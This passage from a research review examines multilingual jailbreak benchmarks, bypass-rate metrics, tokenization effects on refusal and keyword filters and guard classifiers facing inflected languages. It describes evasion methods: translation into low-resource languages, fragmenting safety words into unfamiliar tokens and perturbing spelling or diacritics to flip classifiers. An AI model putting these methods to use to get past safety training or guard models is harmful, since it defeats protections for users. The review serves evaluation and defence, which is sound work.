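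Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge. On a sample of 300 replies, its verdicts on whether a reply was safe matched those of each of two human evaluators 93.2% to 96.6% of the time. That is a good match, but disagreement on 3.4% to 6.8% of replies matters when attack success rates are low, and all the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models in the study had overall rates below 7%.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) score attacks without a judge model in *IndicJR*, a benchmark of 45,216 prompts in twelve South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. In most of the prompts, they instruct the model to reply in JSON, a format that programs can read easily, and to state its decision as REFUSE, COMPLY or ABSTAIN. A program reads the decision, so the scoring doesn't depend on how well a judge model knows the language. If the reply doesn't follow the format, the program records ABSTAIN,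 which lowers the attack success rate of models that handle JSON badly.

In a smaller set of 2,580 prompts, the models can answer freely, and the program searches their replies for a list of refusal phrases in each language. These lists are harder to write for languages with more inflection. The English phrase "can't help" covers both "I can't help" and "we can't help", but Turkish has *yardım edemem* for the first and *yardım edemeyiz* for the second. A program that searched for only one of these forms would count some refusals as successful attacks. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri audited 600 replies in their twelve languages and found substantial agreement between the program and human labels.

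Requiring answers in JSON made the models refuse far more. They typically refused 50% to 70% of harmless tasks, but hardly any when they could answer freely. When the prompts included jailbreak wording, GPT-4o still complied with 51%, a Llama model with 92%, and Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, with 96%. With no required format, all the models complied with nearly 100% of these prompts. A test that requires JSON can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

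Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put the jailbreak wording around harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, so these compliance rates don't measure how often models gave harmful help. They tested harmful requests separately, without jailbreak wording, and checked the replies for unsafe terms or a marker from the prompt. In the JSON tests, 39% of Sarvam 1's replies contained at least one of these, compared with at most 2% of the other models' replies.

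### Averages and the English baseline

An average can combine different kinds of failure. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gives an example in which one model refused too few requests and another refused too many, but a single safety score hid the difference. Separate rates for harmful and harmless requests would have shown it.

Small samples also make results less reliable. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests but 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests translated into five other languages. This is good evidence that it did worse outside English, but the other languages had between 5 and 8 unsafe replies each, too small a difference to rank them. The study's most striking figure, a 24% rate of unsafe replies in Yoruba on one type of request, is based on six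 replies that a small guard model labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

To isolate the effect of translation, researchers can count only the requests that a model handled safely in English. If a model gives safe replies to 900 of 1,000 English requests, and 270 of those 900 get unsafe replies after translation, the bypass rate is 270 / 900, or 30%. Song and colleagues use the same term for the plain percentage of unsafe replies.

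This works well for one model, but it makes models harder to compare, because each has its own set of requests that it handled safely in English. In the invented example below, Model A is the one just described.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with safe replies in English | 900 | 600 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 270 | 150 |
| **Bypass rate** | **30%** | **25%** |
| All requests unsafe after translation | 350 | 450 |
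| **Overall unsafe rate** | **35%** | **45%** |

Model A has the higher bypass rate, but Model B gives more unsafe replies in both languages. A model that often fails in English can have a low bypass rate because the requests it still answers safely are the easiest ones.

Chance also inflates the bypass rate. If a model had a 10% chance of giving an unsafe reply to any request, about 90 of the 900 English requests it first answered safely would get an unsafe reply when repeated in English. Running the English requests twice would show how much of the 30% is due to chance rather than translation.

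An October 2026 study of ten models and 79 languages reported mean attack success rates from 21.9% to 44.4%. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three schemes for conditioning the rate. Broken output from the translation system also confounded the rates. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which model is safest, and some apparent failures may come from the test requests.

The study may be a version of one published in November 2025 by Welo Data, which supplies language data and evaluations to AI developers. That study also used ten models, 79 languages including English, machine translation and an automatic grader. CIO Dive (2025) carried a press release that names David Harper, a data scientist at Welo Data, as the study's lead author. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its summary, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), urges businesses to demand multilingual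 audits. The summary reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figures for individual languages.

According to the summary, translation raised unsafe rates by up to 25 percentage points. The odds of an unsafe reply were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41% to 45%. Word order made no meaningful difference, and Welo Data attributes the pattern to how much data each family has. The result can't show an effect of word structure, because the Niger-Congo family includes languages with word structures as different as those of isiZulu and Yoruba.

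### An item response model

Zhang and colleagues separate the causes of an unsafe reply with a method from exam design. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers on an exam to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. In their version, the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a right answer is a safe reply. The probability that model *j* replies safely to request *i* in language *L* is

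P(safe) = σ( α*ᵢ* × [ (θ*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼL*) − (β*ᵢ* + γ*L* + τ*ᵢL*) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers give more and negative numbers less. The other terms are:

- θ*ⱼ*, the model's general robustness
- δ*ⱼL*, an adjustment for how robust that model is in language *L*
- β*ᵢ*, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ*L*, the extra difficulty of language *L*, which is the same for all requests and models
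- τ*ᵢL*, the prompt-specific gap, which is any further difficulty of this request in this language
- α*ᵢ*, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If a model has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0.5 and α = 1, then θ − β is 1.5 and the probability of a safe reply in English is 82%. In a language with γ = 0.3, the probability falls to 77% if δ and τ are zero. If the request also has a gap of τ = 1.2 in that language, the probability is 50%.

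The data alone can't fully separate a language's difficulty (γ) from the gaps for individual requests in that language (τ), because raising Swahili's difficulty has the same effect as raising the gap of every Swahili request by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests that behaved almost the same in every language and kept their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most of the other gaps were small. Even then, γ combines everything that affects a whole language, including its word structure, its script and the amount of training text.

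The statistical model was fitted to 1.9 million replies to MultiJail prompts in the dataset's ten languages. The replies came from 61 configurations of 16 closed models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, which control how random its replies are. Many configurations share a model, so the 61 amount to far fewer than 61 independent tests.

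In 22 configurations, the models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate of unsafe replies was only about 3%, so its gap between English and low-resource languages involves much smaller numbers.

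Poor comprehension doesn't explain the reversal in Grok. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for replies that showed a failure to understand the request, and it found them in only 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for this, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages.

The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, another multilingual test set. Eight GPT configurations showed it for the first time, while the number of Grok configurations showing it fell by eight. Whether a particular model is weaker in English therefore depends partly on which requests are tested. Zhang and colleagues offer no confirmed explanation. They consider the possibility that requests originally written in English work best in English, but think this is an unlikely cause.

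The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the set of 40 were harder to handle safely than expected from the language's general difficulty, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. Large gaps were especially common for requests about theft and weapons.

The model also predicts results in a language left out of the fitting. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, it rated the safe reply as more likely to be safe about 87.5% of the time, while predictions based on average rates per language did no better than chance. For a new family of language models, however, it did slightly worse than looking up how often other language models had handled the same request safely in the same language.

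### Tests written by native speakers

Better translation can't fix a request that makes little sense in another culture. Native speakers examined 30 of Zhang and colleagues' requests that had unusually large gaps despite perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or US social security numbers. Some requests seemed less threatening in the new language. Translated tests also leave out risks that their English authors never thought of, such as the toxic local products in the Hausa example that Lemofouet and colleagues cite.

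The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, published on 29 July 2026, starts from African languages. The GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, and Zindi, a data-science competition platform, invited people across Africa to find prompts that made language models misbehave. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants made more than 42,000 submissions, and 4,216 tests passed validation. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the validated tests, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1%, Igbo for 9.3% and isiZulu for 6.4% (about 270 tests). The rest are in Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan.

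Harmful instructions are the largest category, at 14.5% of the tests, and unsafe medical advice accounts for 7.7%. Participants used role-play, indirect requests and hypothetical scenarios, so besides local subjects, the tests cover how people phrase such requests in their own languages. The published material includes no results for any model.

Tests like these are also hard to compare across languages. If a model failed more often in isiZulu than in Yoruba, the reason might be that the isiZulu participants wrote harder tests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a dataset that pairs literal translations with culturally adapted versions in Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Comparing the two versions within a language shows the effect of the local content.

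Local content can make an attack more or less effective. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports results for four leading open models in eight example languages. Adapting the requests to local settings raised the attack success rate of Apertus-8B in all eight, but lowered it in most languages for the other three models. Adapted requests still exposed some failures that direct translations had missed, so they are useful even when their average success rate is lower.

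## How long and inflected words are split into tokens

Tokenizers often split Turkish words in places that don't match Turkish grammar. If safety training teaches a model to react to particular tokens, the model might refuse less reliably when a harmful word is split into unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly in English.

### Byte-pair encoding

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary from the sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. Developers run it once, before pretraining:

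1. Cut the text at the spaces, then cut each word into single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text).
2. Count every pair of neighbouring units.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new unit and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, often 100,000 units or more.

To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters or bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. If most of the sample is English, most merges join English sequences, and common English words become single tokens. The tokenizer applies those merges to Turkish words too.

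The table below follows *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", through seven merges. The list is invented, but each sequence is common in English.

| Merge | Found in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | e v l e r i m i z d e n |
| e + n | *open* | e v l e r i m i z d en |
| l + e | *table* | e v le r i m i z d en |
| r + i | *write* | e v le ri m i z d en |
| e + v | *every* | ev le ri m i z d en |
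| i + z | *size* | ev le ri m iz d en |
| ri + m | *trim* | ev le rim iz d en |
| d + en | *garden* | ev le rim iz den |

Turkish grammar divides *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") into *ev-ler-imiz-den*. Two of the five tokens, *ev* and *den*, happen to match morphemes. The other three, *le*, *rim* and *iz*, don't, because they split the plural ending *-ler* and attach its last letter to the first part of *-imiz* ("our").

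The same merges split *evler*, "houses", into *ev*, *le* and *r*, so the plural ending is tokenized differently in this word. *Evlerimizde*, "in our houses", becomes *ev*, *le*, *rim*, *iz*, *d* and *e*. It has one letter fewer than *evlerimizden* but one more token. A model has to learn from many examples that these sequences contain the same noun and the same plural.

*VerChol* gives a similar example from Finnish. *Taloissaan*, "in their houses", consists of *talo-i-ssa-an*, but BPE may split it into *talois* and *saan*. A larger vocabulary would help only to a point, because many word forms are rare. Tamil Wikipedia has 1.85 million distinct word forms, and 60.6% of them occur only once.

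Tokenizers don't always split words worst in agglutinative languages. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) scored tokenizers on whether they split words between the stem and the suffix. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) re-examined those scores for 22 languages and found that English ranked second and five fusional languages ranked above Turkish. When it checked all the morpheme boundaries in a word, neither agglutinative nor fusional languages did consistently better.

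### Fertility and the token ratio

In the invented example, *evlerimizden* is one word cut into five tokens, so its fertility is 5. If "from our houses" takes three tokens in English, its fertility is 1. But the Turkish word does the work of three English words, so the text is only 5/3, or about 1.7, times as long in tokens. This second measure is the token ratio:

token ratio = tokens in the language / tokens in English for the same content

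Some of the extra fertility in Turkish would remain even if every cut followed the grammar. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) works through the sentence *Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük*, "We left our houses and returned to Ankara". Grammatical cuts give its five words 4, 2, 1, 3 and 2 tokens. With the full stop counted as one more word and one more token, the fertility is 13/6, or about 2.17 tokens per word.

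Replacing the first word's four tokens with the five in the table raises the fertility only to 14/6, or about 2.33. Fertility therefore measures the number of pieces, not whether they mean anything. A low value can even indicate poor cuts. *Taloissaan* has four morphemes but only two tokens in the *VerChol* example, and Şakar notes that cutting Turkish along morpheme boundaries usually takes more tokens per word.

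In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) measured fertility on translations of the same texts. The averages below cover the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3.

| Language | Average tokens per word | Range across tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21–1.25 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88–2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16–3.62 |
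| Hungarian | 2.71 | 2.21–3.14 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61–3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29–5.73 |

Much of this order matches differences in word structure, but Ukrainian needs 18% more tokens per word than Polish, which has a similar grammar. Ovcharov attributes the difference partly to a shortage of Ukrainian text in training. The Cyrillic alphabet may also contribute. Bulgarian uses Cyrillic too and averages only 2.33 tokens per word, but its nouns have lost most of their case endings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the alphabet matters.

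The tokenizer also strongly affects how a word is split. Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" (*vidpovidalnist* in Latin letters) into four tokens, while Qwen3 splits it into nine despite having a larger vocabulary. Gemma 2 also produces four tokens, *vid*, *povi*, *dal* and *nist*, but it separates the final *d* of *vidpovid* ("answer"), the word from which "responsibility" derives, and puts it in *dal*.

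Token ratios can be much higher outside Europe. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 languages using the tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Hindi needed more than four times as many. The Odia texts had about as many characters as the English ones, so text length doesn't explain the difference.

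Much of the difference in token counts between languages comes from byte fallback. When a tokenizer has no unit for a character, it uses the character's bytes instead. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, while an Odia or Chinese character takes three. If the tokenizer has few merges for Odia, even a single letter can become several tokens. Mehta and colleagues found that script predicted the token ratio better than resource level did, and that Hindi had a higher ratio than many Latin-script languages that have less text.

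### How splitting could weaken refusal

Safety training examples include only some of the forms a harmful word can take. A Turkish noun has 40 forms even in the simplified count given earlier, and the examples might include only a few. If the model learns to refuse based on the token sequences in those examples, it may refuse less often when a rare sequence expresses the same meaning.

As with translated requests, this helps an attacker only if the model still understands the rare sequence. Mehta and colleagues provide some evidence that models can reassemble split words. The tokenizer cuts the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*, but the researchers could recover *Lay* from the model's activations after the first layer and the whole name after the fifth. They saw the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati. The split should matter little if refusal depends on the reassembled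 word, but it could matter a lot if refusal depends partly on the separate tokens.

### The token-boundary study

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested this idea in English on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Li and colleagues compared tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with tokens that typically begin a compliant reply, such as "Sure":

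gap = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

A positive gap means the model favours a refusal. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With a gap of 2, the most likely refusal opening is about 7 times as probable as the most likely compliant one, and with a gap of 10, about 22,000 times.

They measured the gap on 50 requests from HarmBench, an English set of harmful requests, in three models before and after safety training:

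| Model | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 | +9.0 |

Most of the preference for refusing therefore appeared after pretraining. This counts against the rival explanation that models respond weakly to rare tokens simply because they saw them less often in pretraining, since the base models had little preference for refusing that rare tokens could weaken. But the safety-trained versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

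Li and colleagues then altered the requests so that important words split into unfamiliar tokens but stayed readable to people. Depending on the model, the gap became negative for 80% to 100% of the requests where it had been positive. They checked the full reply in 167 of these cases, and 48% of the replies were harmful. So the first token is an important part of a refusal, but a model can begin a reply compliantly and still give no harmful help.

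To test whether the models understood the broken words, Li and colleagues asked them to complete 20 fragmented safety-related words. Each model got between 6 and 12 right (30% to 60%). The researchers conclude that the models understand fragments they haven't learned to refuse. That may be true of the words the models recognised, but every model missed at least 8, which may be one reason why about half of the replies were harmless.

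Other results support their explanation more strongly. The researchers found no deliberately fragmented requests among 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, although the models' own training data isn't public. In all six models tested, altering safety-related words reduced refusals more than altering neutral words did. The difference held in four of the six when a judge model checked responses for harmful content instead of missing refusals.

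The results don't carry over directly to Turkish. The researchers searched for alterations that lowered the gap, while Turkish suffixes follow grammar. Models also rarely see fragmented English words, but they see common Turkish words split into several tokens throughout pretraining. The closest parallel would be a rare form of a Turkish word whose common forms appear in the safety training.

### Same text, different tokens

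A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, *evlerimizden* could also be split into *ev*, *ler*, *im*, *iz* and *den* if the vocabulary contains those units. Researchers call the split that the tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization and all others non-canonical. These tokenizations can be compared with only the tokens changing, since the spelling and meaning stay the same.

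Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, made this comparison in 27 languages. They gave three models ordinary tasks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. These are the average losses, as a share of the model's score with canonical tokenization:

| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
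|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random tokenization reduced performance more in languages where the canonical tokenization already used many tokens per word. Differences in training data could produce this pattern, but a comparison within English, where the language and script are constant, gave a similar result. Among science questions with the same outcome under canonical tokenization, each extra token per word cut the odds of a correct answer under random tokenization by about two thirds. However, questions with more tokens per word probably also contain rarer words, which could contribute to this effect.

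The study provides less evidence about the most fragmented languages. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine of them, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main comparison because Qwen's usual tokenization of these languages was already close to one token per character.

Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations made the models more robust. Ghosh and Jyothi used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning on English text alone also helped in other languages. Deliberately sampling a wide variety of tokenizations worked best overall.

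They didn't test refusals, so it isn't clear whether the same remedy would make models safer. They cite a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues in which non-canonical tokenizations of harmful requests got past safety training, but that study covered only English. Li and colleagues had less success with a related remedy. They fine-tuned models to refuse fragmented requests, which made the attacks much less effective in three of the five model families but raised over-refusal in those three by 19 to 61 percentage points. It may be easier to train a model to understand unusual tokenizations than to train it to refuse only the harmful requests written in them.

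### Scarce data and script

Languages with little training text often have high fertility, because their sequences are rarely frequent enough for BPE to merge. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower where fertility was higher in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, but only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Lundin and colleagues state that they can't separate fertility from the amount of training data.

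*LAMB* (2026) comes closer to separating the two because it compares tokenizers within a single language, Latin. It found that models whose tokenizers had lower fertility did better at tasks such as identifying parts of speech, and it attributes some of this to overlap between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The LAMB model, which used different text for each, had the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models but also scored the highest. High fertility therefore doesn't always mean poor performance in a heavily inflected language.

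*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of fertility and data statistically. It measured a direction in a model's activations linked to the model's role as an assistant. In languages with high fertility, this direction tended to be weaker and less similar to its English counterpart. Once the analysis included each language's share of Common Crawl, fertility no longer predicted the direction's strength (p = 0.544), but it still predicted its similarity to English (p = 0.005). The Common Crawl share predicted both. Fertility may therefore have some effect of its own on a model's internal behaviour, but this study didn't measure refusals either.

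Fertility also varies with script, as the high token ratios for Odia and Hindi show, so comparing Finnish with Polish would be easier to interpret than comparing Finnish with Odia.

### IndicSafe's tokenization check

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, investigated whether tokenizers caused differences in safety between twelve South Asian languages. They gave ten chat models the same 500 prompts in each language. A model's replies to the same prompt received the same safety label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time.

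Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of the translated prompts through the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R. Neither tokenizer produced any unknown tokens, the placeholders for text a tokenizer can't represent. Fertility was also modest, at 1.33 tokens per word for IndicBERT and 1.47 for XLM-R. They concluded that poor coverage of the scripts didn't cause the differences.

This check provides almost no evidence of how the chat models split the prompts. IndicBERT and XLM-R are encoders, models that analyse text instead of writing replies. The ten models tested were instead versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama, Command, Qwen and Mistral, which have their own tokenizers. The lack of unknown tokens is also uninformative, because a tokenizer with byte fallback can represent any text, however many pieces it needs.

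Tokenizers for newer chat models can produce many more tokens per word in the same languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its developers started with a tokenizer that averaged 3.55 tokens per word across eight Indian languages, from 2.05 in Hindi to 4.97 in Malayalam. Their own version averaged 2.18.

In IndicSafe, Qwen 1.5 gave ambiguous replies to 53.8% of the Odia prompts, the highest rate for any model and language. If its tokenizer handles Odia as badly as Qwen3's does, token splitting could be part of the reason. But the model has only 7 billion parameters, so it may instead be weak in Odia generally. Running the same prompts through the ten models' own tokenizers, where these are public, would be a better check.

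### Is there a direct link to refusal?

In their other benchmark, IndicJR, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared tokenization with jailbreak success. The underlying tasks were harmless. The correlations had a magnitude of about 0.3, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. One of the measures was bytes per character, which drops when someone writes Hindi in Latin letters, so the result can't separate an effect of splitting from an effect of script.

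*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The study measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, in six open models and 38 languages, including Turkish, Polish and Czech. For each opinion, the researchers compared two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability per token. Some of the opinions supported illegal or dangerous acts.

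Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 57.2% of the time in five languages that are rare in instruction-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Odia. Agreement rose with fertility (the average number of tokens per word) in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. The link was weaker in Gemma 3 and in Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-M agreed about as often in low-resource languages (19.5%) as in high-resource ones (20.5%), but it agreed 56.8% of the time in those five rare languages.

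Sarvam-M differs from Mistral in its training data as well as its tokenizer, and either could explain its results. The study therefore can't show that safety depends on the vocabulary, although Shah and colleagues call the results causal evidence for this. A model that couldn't read Khmer might also choose between two replies almost at random, which would give a rate near 50%, close to several of the averages for the rarest languages. Guessing wouldn't explain the rates above 70% that some models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But these languages also have little training text and their own scripts, and Khmer and Lao have very little inflection, so their high rates can't be due to rich morphology.

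No published study appears to compare refusal rates with the fertility of each model's tokenizer across morphologically rich languages. The same gap exists for guard models, which also have to recognise words from their tokens. To test directly whether token splitting affects refusals, native Turkish speakers could write pairs of Turkish requests with the same meaning, one using word forms that the tokenizer splits into few tokens and the other using forms that it splits into many. If a model understood both versions equally well but refused the heavily split one less often, script and the scarcity of Turkish data would be much less likely explanations.

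## Filters and guard models faced with many word forms

The simplest filter checks each request against a list of forbidden words. It is fast and easy to inspect. English words have few forms, so an English list needs only a few entries per word, while a list in a language such as Turkish can need dozens.

### The forms of one noun

The Turkish noun *kitap*, "book", has two numbers, six cases and seven options for the possessor (six persons, or none). That makes 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 combinations, compared with 40 in the simplified count given earlier. Some combinations share a spelling, such as *kitapları*, which can mean "their book", "their books" or "his books". That leaves 58 distinct spellings, whereas English has *book* and *books*.

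Searching for every word that begins with *kitap*, instead of listing all 58 spellings, finds only 32 of them. It misses the other 26, including *kitabımız* ("our book"), because the *p* becomes *b* before a suffix that starts with a vowel. Searching for *kita* finds all 58, but also *kitabe* ("inscription"). In isiZulu, searching for the start of *umuntu* ("person") misses the plural, *abantu* ("people"), because the two words begin differently.

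Stemming and lemmatization reduce each word to a common form before the filter checks it against the list. A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, while a lemmatizer looks for the dictionary form. A learned classifier, such as a guard model, needs no list and evaluates the whole text.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Spellings on the list | All other forms, and misspellings |
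| Stemming | Forms with regular endings, such as Polish *mapą* and *mapami* (from *mapa*, "map") | Forms whose stem changes, such as *ręka* and *ręce* ("hand" and "hands") |
| Lemmatization | Regular and irregular forms in its dictionary | Misspellings, new slang, and ambiguous forms such as Polish *mam* ("I have" or "of mums") |
| Learned classifier | Unlisted words, and harm that depends on context | Forms, spellings and languages that were rare in its training data |

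List-based methods also ignore context. They may block a question about killing a frozen computer program and let through a harmful request that uses only ordinary words. A classifier can avoid both mistakes, but it has no word list to check for missing forms, so researchers have to find its gaps by testing.

### Morpheus and English word forms

Research on changed word forms is older than today's chat models. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, wanted to know whether language software treated second-language and dialect speakers fairly, since these speakers often use inflections differently from standard English. They built Morpheus (unrelated to Şakar's tokenizer paper of the same name), which swaps the nouns, verbs and adjectives in an English sentence for other forms of the same words. Its objective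 is

*x′* = the version *x*ᶜ that maximises *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*ᶜ))

Here *f* is the model under test, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. Morpheus searches for the combination of word forms that gives the highest loss. Checking every combination would take too long, so it approximates the worst case by choosing the form of one word at a time.

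One altered question reads "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A model that had correctly answered "2018" to the original found no answer in the passage when given this version. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for question answering (overlap with the correct answer) and English-to-French translation (BLEU, or overlap with a human translation).

| Task and model | Original text | Random word forms | Forms chosen by Morpheus |
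|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, BERT | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Questions, SpanBERT | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Translation, ConvS2S | 40.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| Translation, Transformer-big | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

Random changes alone caused more than half of the loss in translation. In question answering, most of the loss came from the search.

Plural nouns and *-ing* forms were uncommon in the original questions, and their frequency changed markedly in the altered ones. Tan and colleagues suspect that the models failed on forms that were rare in the training data. The effect of further training on sentences with varied word forms supports this. After one pass of this training, SpanBERT lost only 4.7% of its score when the search was run again, compared with 21.5% before, and its score on normal questions fell by less than two points.

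Tan and colleagues didn't test refusals or the detection of harmful text. Their method would also work differently in Turkish. An English reader can usually guess what a sentence with the wrong endings means. In 84% of ratings, native US speakers judged it at least somewhat likely that an altered question kept its meaning. Turkish endings carry more of the meaning. For example, changing *kitabımızdan* to *kitabınızda* turns "from our book" into "in your book". Turkish has many more forms to search through, but a smaller share of them would preserve the request.

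### Polish and Arabic classifiers

Newer studies have tested richly inflected languages. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) tested Bielik (a Polish model), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on Polish classification tasks, including judging reviews, finding unfair contract clauses and detecting cyberbullying. They used a small classifier, the proxy model, to estimate which words mattered most for each task, then altered one to ten of those words.

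Of these tasks, cyberbullying detection is the most similar to a guard model's work. The table shows the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong, averaged over the number of altered words.

| Change | Bielik | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters confused in scanning | 48.8 | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 45.2 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| Spaces inside words | 38.3 | 21.4 | 9.3 |
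| Related words | 17.3 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Common spelling mistakes | 15.6 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Missing diacritics | 8.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

About 87% of the test messages are harmless, so many of the new errors may be false alarms, and these rates don't measure how often bullying would get past a filter. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that altering the most important words could make parts of a text unintelligible to people. None of their ten kinds of change replaced one grammatical form of a word with another.

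For Arabic, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five classifiers on whether tweets were positive or negative. The study, from July 2026, included adding diacritics (here, the short-vowel marks that everyday Arabic omits), replacing conjunctions with similar ones and paraphrasing whole sentences. These are the accuracies in percent:

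| Model | Original | Added diacritics | Changed conjunctions | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 | 36 | 14 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 | 97.5 | 14 |
| CAMeLBERT | 95 | 15 | 73.5 | 22 |
| mBERT | 87 | 45 | 83 | 28 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 | 55 | 11 |

The large drop from added diacritics should be easy to prevent. The training tweets contained no diacritics, and deleting the added ones would restore the original text. Polish needs more care, because its diacritics distinguish words such as *kąt* ("angle") and *kat* ("executioner").

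The paraphrase results are less convincing. Alajmi and colleagues paraphrased with a summarising model, which changed 83% of the text on average. The average similarity in meaning was only 61% on one measure and 39% on another. In their example, "A friend is one who comforts you in hard times" became roughly "The friend in hard times". Random guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time, so accuracies of 11% to 28% suggest many paraphrases changed the sentiment, or something else about the test favoured wrong answers.

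Training on altered examples raised accuracy on paraphrases by 33 to 48 percentage points. It helped much less with diacritics, where AraBERT reached only 22.6% accuracy.

### What this means for guard models

Guard models are also classifiers, so typos and unfamiliar marks could change their outputs in the same way. Tan and colleagues varied inflection, but only in English, while the Polish and Arabic studies varied spelling, word choice and phrasing. None of them gave a guard model the same harmful request in several correct grammatical forms, so they don't show whether correct grammatical variation would also change its output.

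Polish offers a simple way to test whether a guard model's verdict changes with word form, because first-person past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender. "I bought a map" is *kupiłem mapę* when a man says it and *kupiłam mapę* when a woman does. A harmful request should get the same verdict with either ending. The same test would work for classifiers that use a chat model's internal activations.

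### A guard model for Polish

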